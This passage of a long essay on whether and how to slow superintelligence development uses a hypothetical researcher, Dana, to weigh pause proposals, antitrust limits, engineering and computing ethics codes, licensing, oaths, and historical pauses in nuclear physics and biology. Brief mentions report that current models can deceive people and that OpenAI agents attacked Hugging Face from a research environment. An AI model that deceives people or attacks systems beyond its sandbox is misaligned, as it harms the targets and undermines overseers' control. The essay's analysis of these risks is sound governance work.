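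Some people doubt that China is racing at all. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has allowed some shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to benefit from it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a racing government would have good reason to hide it. But if China isn't racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, such talk raises enmity, which offsets some of the safety gained from a longer lead.

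The lead may also be too short to reduce the risk much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. On Dana's figures, a six-month pause reduces the risk from 10 percent to 9.75 percent. A joint pause by the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, which would reduce the risk to about 9 percent.

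Amodei is more optimistic about short delays. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Dana's straight line is too pessimistic about the years just before superintelligence, and even a brief pause then would be very valuable.

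Countries can reduce some of the danger without trusting each other. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it put on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods for the same reason, since no government wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence.

### Slowing down together

If developers race because each expects the others to continue, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down at once. Many insiders want this. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July statement on slowing AI development, so people at rival companies want to be able to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

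Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company and check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He still opposes a general pause. In November he set out principles for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. On Dana's figures, a 90-day wait lowers the risk by only about an eighth of a percentage point, so to reduce the risk much, the waits would have to be frequent or the research done during them unusually productive.

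Scher and colleagues propose something much stricter. Under their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and inspectors would monitor any large collection of AI chips. This would stop frontier development, possibly for decades. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

In the United States, even a private agreement to pause might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Inspections and penalties would make the pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that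 the agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

The legal threat became a lawsuit about a week after Amodei's September essay. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a claim that the four companies coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could easily go on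 to discuss prices.

Felstead opposes a general exemption too. He would prefer official guidance on narrow safety agreements or, better still, a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Companies that obeyed such a law wouldn't be conspiring. The law would also bind the least cautious developer, which a voluntary agreement can't do.

So far the US government has chosen a voluntary approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump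 rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

These obstacles give companies a partial excuse for not having agreed to stop, but they don't prevent a company from pausing by itself or supporting a law that would bind everyone. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that makes such a promise and works hard to bring about those conditions has a much better defence than one that merely points to its rivals.

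### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

Some people think no agreement could succeed for long. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems meant to automate jobs, argues that people have little control over which technologies they develop. It cites inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and similar technologies that arose in civilisations with no contact. It concludes that AI will eventually automate all work, and that our only real choice is whether to speed this up. Altman similarly said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

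Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one inventor is replaceable. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what happens when every inventor is subject to the same law. A technology also won't necessarily be pursued just because it is possible. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but no airline replaced it with another supersonic plane after it retired in 2003, mainly because such flights made little commercial sense. Karpf argues that technology follows money, and that regulation can change where the money is.

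Frontier AI is also easier to restrict than a telephone, because training it takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a ban might only delay it.

Dana thinks timing matters greatly even if superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2047, because on Dana's figures, delaying it from 2027 to 2047 would remove the entire risk of extinction.

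## What the codes of computing and engineering require

In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids its members to sign or seal plans that don't meet engineering standards. If the client insists, the member must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. A member asked to approve an unsafe bridge must therefore refuse even if another engineer would approve it.

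Rules like this are a useful check on Dana's reasoning, because people in similar jobs agreed to them without superintelligence in mind. They firmly put the public ahead of an employer, but they are much less help in choosing between two things the public wants, such as safety from extinction and a cure for cancer.

### Putting the public first

The first rule in the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. A confidentiality agreement is a poor excuse for not reporting a danger. NSPE's ethics board ruled that an engineer who had agreed to keep a structural report confidential acted unethically by not telling the authorities about electrical and mechanical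 faults.

The ruling is relevant to AI companies, whose staff know a great deal that the public doesn't. But while an engineer who finds faulty wiring can call the local building department, no American agency yet has the job of deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to train, so it is unclear whom Dana should call.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also makes public safety paramount, and its members must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. Under its bylaws (IEEE, 2022), the penalties for a serious violation are a formal reprimand, loss of a senior grade, suspension and expulsion. Two-thirds of a hearing board must find a violation, and two-thirds of the directors must confirm it. IEEE has enforced its code, announcing a five-year suspension under the clause on harassment in its *Notice to Membership* (2023), but a suspended member can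 keep working as an engineer.

The bylaws also let IEEE support engineers who risk their livelihoods by following its code, and IEEE can file arguments in a court case as part of that support. This could matter more to Dana than the threat of expulsion, although IEEE can decline to help.

### Extraordinary care with machine learning

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), an international society for computing professionals, deals with AI more directly. It requires members to avoid harm and report any signs of risk that might lead to it. If their leaders do nothing, members may have to "blow the whistle", but only after careful checking, because misguided warnings can also do harm.

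ACM members must also take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must either reassess it frequently as it evolves in use or not deploy it.

This clause fits frontier AI well, since Anthropic has told investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline. But it has two weaknesses when the harm is extinction. Reassessment helps only if people survive the first unforeseen harm. The clause also applies only to deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a research environment, before anyone had deployed them.

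Under a more drastic clause, on security, the best option "may be to not implement the system" where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. When a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no appropriate standard of care exists, leaders have an extra duty to make sure that someone develops one. Executives therefore can't use the field's lack of standards as a defense.

Enforcement begins with a complaint, usually within 180 days of the alleged violation. That limit suits complaints about plagiarism much better than complaints about research whose dangers may appear years later. Under the procedures in force in 2022, ACM could admonish members, bar them from its conferences and journals, or expel them. It could also decline a complaint about something already before a court or under government investigation, which would give it grounds to stay out of a dispute over the Hugging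 Face attack. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, notes that some people want ACM to disclose more about the violations it finds.

The strictest wording is in the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which a joint committee with ACM wrote for software engineers in the 1990s. They may approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", and they must disclose actual and potential dangers to the public. Managers may not ask anyone to violate the code of ethics, nor may they punish anyone for raising ethical concerns.

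This code applies to "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", including people who have never joined a professional society, but it has no penalties of its own.

### What a conference can demand

Academic AI researchers often care more about publishing at the right conferences than about belonging to a society. In 2020 one of the most prestigious, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, but it switched to a checklist the following year (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). Authors answer each question with yes, no or "not applicable", and NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors don't need a separate section on broader impacts but should still consider the harm their work might do.

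NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. Under it, authors should consider whether their technology could foreseeably "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects. The code prohibits research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, as well as work that facilitates illegal activity. A method for training much more capable models would normally fall under neither ban. An author could consider the risk of extinction, describe it honestly and publish the method without breaking the code.

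According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, ethics reviewers examine a paper only if someone flags a concern during the technical review. NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's publication status and inform the author's employer of a violation. These penalties are serious for an academic, but NeurIPS can't withdraw a paper that a company never published because it keeps its best training methods secret.

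### The Asilomar principles

Of these codes, only the Asilomar AI Principles name existential risk. AI researchers and experts in other fields drew them up in January 2017 at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California. They adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 percent of the participants. The signatories include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

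One principle requires planning and mitigation for AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Others call for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and for developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

If that means expected deaths, Dana's 10 percent amounts to about 13 years of deaths from all causes worldwide. Charles Jones's economic model, in which a 1 percent risk could justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP on safety, suggests how large a proportionate effort might be. But the principle covers only the effort to reduce a risk, not whether a company that spent that much could go ahead if a 3 percent risk remained.

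| Text | Whom it covers | Closest it comes to extinction | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSPE | Members | Danger to life | State boards can revoke licences under similar rules |
| IEEE | Members | Danger to the public | Expulsion |
| ACM | Members | Unpredictable machine learning systems | Expulsion |
| IEEE Computer Society | Anyone claiming to be a software engineer | Potential danger to the public | None of its own |
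| NeurIPS | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Foreseeable deaths from side effects | Loss of publication and future sanctions |
| Asilomar AI Principles | Nobody formally | Names existential risk | None |

### What Dana would have to do

Suppose Dana is a software engineer who belongs to ACM and IEEE. Dana would first have to put the 10 percent estimate in writing, because software engineers must provide realistic quantitative estimates of a project's outcomes and assess their uncertainty. An honest version might be "about 10 percent if someone builds superintelligence now, but informed people give figures from under 1 percent to 80 percent, and the evidence is mostly judgement". Dana couldn't endorse a safety report that left this estimate out.

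Dana would then have to give the estimate to managers. If they ignored it, Dana might have to go further. ACM members must normally keep their employers' secrets, but they may disclose evidence of a violation of the law, the organisation's own rules or the ACM code to appropriate authorities. A letter to a regulator therefore fits the code better than a leak to a newspaper, though following the code does not guarantee Dana legal protection.

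Dana would also have to refuse to approve a superintelligence, because nobody could call a system safe while believing that it had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. A safe system can still carry some risk, since otherwise no one could approve the software in a car's brakes.

It is less clear what Dana may do short of giving approval. At a frontier company, hundreds of people work on a model and only a few sign off on it. A narrow reading of the rule would let Dana design the training method, run the experiments and fix the bugs, as long as someone else signed off. A broader reading is more plausible, because software engineers must also avoid associating with businesses that conflict with their code of ethics. If Dana's managers planned to launch a superintelligence that nobody had good reason to think was safe, Dana would have to leave.

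But Dana isn't building a superintelligence today. Evan Hubinger, who fears extinction, still considers present models low-risk, and Dana might honestly approve the next one. Yet each model also helps the company build its successor. The codes cover the safety of the system an engineer is working on, but have no clear rule for a safe product that brings a dangerous one closer. Bridge engineers rarely have this problem, because a sound bridge doesn't make the next one more likely to collapse.

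Under the ACM code, a professional's own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" to whether to take an assignment, so the decision can't be left to a manager. The software engineering code adds a useful test of how a reasonably well-informed public would view the decision. Most American adults surveyed in 2025 wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe, if ever. Respondents may not have been well informed, but Dana would need a reason to think that better information would change their minds.

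### A small chance of losing everything

The NSPE and IEEE codes make the public's "safety, health, and welfare" paramount together. A researcher who hopes to cure ageing can therefore appeal to the same clause as one who fears extinction, so the clause does not establish that any risk of extinction outweighs any benefit.

Suppose the risk from superintelligence were one in a million and success would prevent half of all deaths. Launching would cause 8,200 expected deaths, while each year of waiting would allow about 31 million deaths that success would have prevented. An engineer who refused to launch for safety reasons would be sacrificing a great deal of the public's health. At Dana's 10 percent, on the same assumption about medical benefits, waiting a year saves more lives than it loses. The codes give engineers no way to determine where between these two cases the answer changes.

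The codes also don't settle whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. The NSPE code mentions future generations only in encouraging, but not requiring, engineers to protect the environment for them. The ACM code treats all people as stakeholders in computing but doesn't specify whether that includes people who may never be born. It requires members to undo or reduce any harm they cause by accident, which would be impossible after extinction.

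The drafters didn't intend the codes to resolve every dilemma. ACM describes its code as a basis for making decisions and says explicitly that it is not an algorithm. This is reasonable, because a single numerical limit couldn't sensibly cover websites, pacemakers and superintelligence. Other industries don't rely on codes of ethics for their risk limits either. American nuclear engineers work to limits set by their regulator, while AI researchers have general principles but no equivalent numerical limits from a regulator.

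The codes still don't permit Dana to put a salary, loyalty to the company or a product deadline ahead of public safety. A good reason for Dana to continue has to be a benefit to the public or a reduction in the danger.

### Whether codes change what people do

A code of ethics is of little practical use if it doesn't change what people do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical choices. They explicitly told one group to consider the ACM code, compared its answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

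The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code just before they decide doesn't greatly change their decisions, but it can't rule out a modest effect. If 168 people were split into two equal groups and about half chose the ethical option in a given scenario, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points between the groups, but would usually miss a difference of 5 points. Combining the 11 scenarios helps, but a small effect would still be hard to find.

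The participants also made hypothetical choices, with no manager to defy and no job to lose, so the study couldn't test some of the ways professional codes are supposed to work. For example, a worried employee can show a manager the clause that forbids an instruction, and someone who expects punishment may behave better.

Some evidence supports the idea that punishment matters. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined about 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. It found that merely having a code made no detectable difference after accounting for other features of the workplace, but that enforcing one did. Much of this research is correlational, so part of the explanation may be that companies with honest managers are more likely to enforce their codes.

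Research on AI agents that break into computer systems is closer to Dana's situation, because the researchers build something that others could use to do harm. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews how researchers in this field deal with ethics, and has since been updated to cover 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. In 57 percent of the papers, the researchers recognised that their work was dual-use, meaning that it was done for good ends but its results could also cause serious harm. Only 15 percent of the papers reported a concrete countermeasure. Counting generic advice, such as telling defenders to secure their systems, raises that figure to about a third.

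In 91 percent of the 54 papers, the researchers described precautions in their own laboratories, such as isolating the agent from other systems. They released the code for 39 percent of the papers, which let anyone direct the agent at a new target. Only two papers acknowledged that better AI models would make the agents easier to abuse.

Among the 31 papers whose authors recognised the danger, 23 percent reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with 4 percent of the rest. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. The review shows that authors often name a danger without reporting any action against it, though they may have taken steps they didn't report. Most of the papers predate the stricter rules that major security conferences have set for 2026, so the review can't show that those rules will fail. Happe and Cito are still sceptical, because authors can satisfy most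 of the new rules by writing about harm rather than preventing it. Dana could run into the same problem with a checklist with questions about extinction.

*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey that asked specialists in software that writes text about the harm their field might do. Two of the 23 respondents saw little point in the exercise, and one of them compared it to asking about the dangers of matches or a kitchen sink. Others listed fake news, fraud, lost jobs and patients who might die because of bad advice, but none listed extinction. The survey's mailing list had more than 400 members, so these replies are weak evidence about the whole field.

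### Why AI researchers have no licence

Engineering and medical codes get much of their force from the state. If a medical board takes away a doctor's licence, the doctor can no longer legally practise. American states require a licensed engineer's seal on the plans for many buildings and bridges. By contrast, an AI researcher who loses every professional membership can keep working.

Software engineers have had chances to become a licensed profession. Texas began licensing them in 1998, but ACM's council opposed licensing the following year because it considered it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. A national licensing exam for software engineers ran from 2013 to 2019 and attracted only 81 candidates. Few employers or clients required the licence, so engineers had little reason to get one. Most states also exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers and other companies,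 and a similar exemption for AI companies would leave out the people whose work matters most.

The best argument for licensing AI researchers is that it would weaken the excuse that someone else will do the work. If a researcher refuses to approve a training run, the company can now ask a colleague. If the law required a licensed person to approve the run, and anyone who approved an unsafe one could lose their licence, the colleague would also have a reason to refuse. Such refusals could delay the industry far longer than one researcher's refusal would. Licensing would also protect cautious employees, who could tell their managers that approving an unsafe run could end their careers.

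Licensing works best when examiners know what competent practice looks like. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a beam and check it against a published standard. Nobody has a comparable method for superintelligence, so an honest licensing board would in effect ban building it. If the board instead tested candidates on methods that work for today's models, it might give the public false confidence in much more capable models.

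Established researchers might also use licensing to keep others out. Independent researchers who find flaws in a company's models might be unable to get a licence, particularly if the company's staff wrote the exam. And a licensing requirement in California would not bind a laboratory in another country.

A professional society probably couldn't avoid these difficulties by writing a pause into its code. NSPE, the engineering association, had to remove the ban on competitive bidding from its code after losing in the Supreme Court in 1978. An ACM rule against training models above a certain size could run into the same antitrust problem.

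A narrower scheme would license only the few people who approve the largest training runs. A named person would have to sign for each run and could lose the right to sign for another. This wouldn't supply the missing safety standard, but it would reduce the problem of many hands, because at least one person could no longer blame everyone else. Academics and independent researchers wouldn't need a licence. The scheme might also stay useful longer than a licence for ordinary researchers, whose work AI systems are increasingly able to do.

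### Whether an oath would help

An oath would be much easier to introduce than a licence, and it can more easily apply across borders. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted a version of the Hippocratic oath for people who work on AI. Supporters of such oaths hope that a public promise will make researchers see themselves as members of a profession with duties to strangers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that promises affect behaviour. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, found that people who signed an oath to tell the truth were less likely to lie in a game where lying could pay. But the participants made their decisions soon after signing, for small sums. An AI researcher might have to keep an oath for decades while holding shares worth millions.

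The Netherlands has tried to give an oath more force. Since 2015, employees of Dutch banks have had to swear or affirm that they will act with integrity, and a disciplinary body can fine them up to €25,000 or ban them from banking for up to three years. A similar system for AI companies would have many of the advantages of a licence without requiring an exam, but it would still need a definition of misconduct.

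An oath to "do no harm" would be too vague, because Dana could take it as a reason to stop work on superintelligence, while a colleague who hoped to end ageing could take it as a reason to hurry. An oath to tell managers and regulators one's honest estimate of the risk would be less ambitious but easier to enforce. Both could keep it, and investigators could compare what they told regulators with what they had written to colleagues.

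## How other sciences handle research that could cause a catastrophe

Professional codes and oaths have rarely stopped a line of research, but a few groups of scientists have stopped one, or tried to, before anyone could prove it was dangerous. Physicists tried to keep nuclear fission secret in 1939, molecular biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers did the same in 2012. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of a new kind of organism.

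### Nuclear physics

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He saw that if one neutron could make a nucleus release two, the process might repeat and grow explosively. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money, because he had patented the idea.

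In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one was possible and taking precautions. AI researchers now disagree about superintelligence in much the same way.

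By March the Columbia physicists had found that each fission released about two neutrons, barely enough to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, who wanted to delay publication. Under the plan, journals would record when each paper arrived, so that nobody lost credit, but wouldn't print it. Szilard and his friends then won over a rival group in Washington, two prominent British physicists and the editor of the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr also agreed to help, although he doubted the plan would work.

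The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, and Joliot refused. His team had read a mistaken press report that Americans had already published a similar result. They also believed in openness, worried about losing funding for nuclear power research, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. German scientists wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government. Both countries then started official research programmes.

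Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay another. Turner's paper described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee had no government authority, but within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission.

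Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and he reluctantly kept his measurement secret. German physicists mismeasured carbon's absorption and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart says that publishing Fermi's measurement "might conceivably" have changed the war's course.

But secrecy protected the lead of the country that went on to build and use the bomb. Physicists also accepted censorship much more readily once they had an enemy to keep secrets from. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the censorship scheme six months earlier.

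In 1945 some of the atomic bomb's builders tried to influence how the government used it. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that they were a "small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" and that this knowledge gave them a duty to speak. They predicted that bombing Japan without warning would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of senior scientists that included Fermi advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report.

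In 1945, Franck and colleagues thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. They had little influence, partly because they spoke only five weeks before the first American test, when the government no longer needed much from them.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb, Rotblat asked to go home. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that security officers produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy, and that although he easily refuted it, they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was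 leaving.

Rotblat later asked why colleagues with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples and were happy to leave moral decisions to others. Nothing suggests that his departure delayed the bomb, and he couldn't use it to persuade others to leave because he had to keep his reasons secret.

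Rotblat achieved more afterwards by helping to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk unofficially. Twenty-two scientists attended the first, in July 1957. British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* credits the movement's working groups with contributing to the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That is the movement's own account, but the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) also cited Pugwash's efforts against nuclear arms when it awarded the Peace Prize to the movement and Rotblat.

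Physicists did more to limit nuclear weapons after the first ones had exploded than to prevent them beforehand. If AI caused human extinction, researchers would have no chance to respond afterward.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that the recombinant DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

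Other researchers soon put new genes into *E. coli*. In July 1974, a group of prominent biologists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore et al., 1974), a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The biologists admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated. Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

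It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers would draw up their own principles 42 years later. They decided that most of the work could resume if the strength of the containment matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

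- For minimal risk, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at work.
- For low risk, they also kept outsiders away and used safety cabinets for work that might produce a fine spray.
- For moderate risk, they added gloves and lower air pressure in the room, so that air flowed inwards, and used organisms that grew poorly outside the laboratory.
- For high risk, they needed airlocks, showers on leaving and rigorously tested organisms.

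The participants agreed to put off a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, because the experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. One level of containment required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, and Congress never passed a law to regulate the research. Within a few years experience showed that the danger was small, and NIH relaxed the guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say the early fears appear to have been "greatly overstated". NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy for all biological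 hazards.

Exaggerated fears don't make the pause a mistake, since it postponed some experiments by months at a time when nobody knew how dangerous they were. It also worked because biologists could learn how dangerous the experiments were fairly cheaply and safely, for example by testing whether weakened bacteria survived. On Dana's figures, a seven-month pause across the AI industry would barely lower the risk of extinction. For a short pause to be as useful as the one in 1974, AI researchers would need a way to learn whether superintelligence is dangerous without building it.

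Critics of Asilomar object that scientists set the rules for themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* points out that nobody from the developing world attended and that the organisers kept ethics and deliberate misuse off the agenda. As *Trust in Science* notes, Berg later wrote that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

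The participants also had a stake in the answer. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, the Yale scientist Francis Black complained that precautions would slow cancer research, and said "it behooves us to accept some risk". He thought even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives the research would save, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. This resembles Nick Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence, except that Black was mainly discussing a risk to laboratory workers.

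The Asilomar rules turned out stricter than necessary, so self-interest doesn't seem to have made them too lax. The critics have a stronger case against the scientists' choice of questions. The conference concentrated on leaks from laboratories, which biologists knew how to assess, and left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as the genetically modified crops that later caused decades of conflict. Similarly, if AI companies wrote their own rules, they might test models thoroughly for dangers they can measure and say little about who should decide whether to build superintelligence.

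### Engineered influenza

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar with a hybrid virus. Both teams hoped to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in nature.

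This time the alarm came mainly from outside the project. In December the US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make the virus more transmissible, and later extended it to a year. The advisers changed their minds in March after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers that spring and summer. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it didn't keep the methods secret.

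The dispute returned in 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at American government laboratories. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. People call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new abilities. The pause lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. In its first four years the review panel considered only three projects.

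Experts never agreed on how dangerous the work was, and the American government acted without waiting for them to agree. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, and could be expected to kill between 2,000 and 1.4 million people. Fouchier replied that an escape leading to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is more than three million times Fouchier's. That gap is much wider than the one between the best-known estimates of extinction risk from AI.

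US policy has changed several times since. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued new rules on dual-use research, due to take effect a year later. The day before they took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and demanded stricter rules within 120 days. The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement in July, about ten months late. It forbids federal funding for work that could seriously harm society in any of seven ways, such as helping a germ spread or evade vaccines. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition.

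Funding agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to explain how they will apply the policy. The 2025 suspension continues until they do so and an independent review body is operating. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that 40 projects remain suspended (*Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial*, 2026). About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

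### Mirror life

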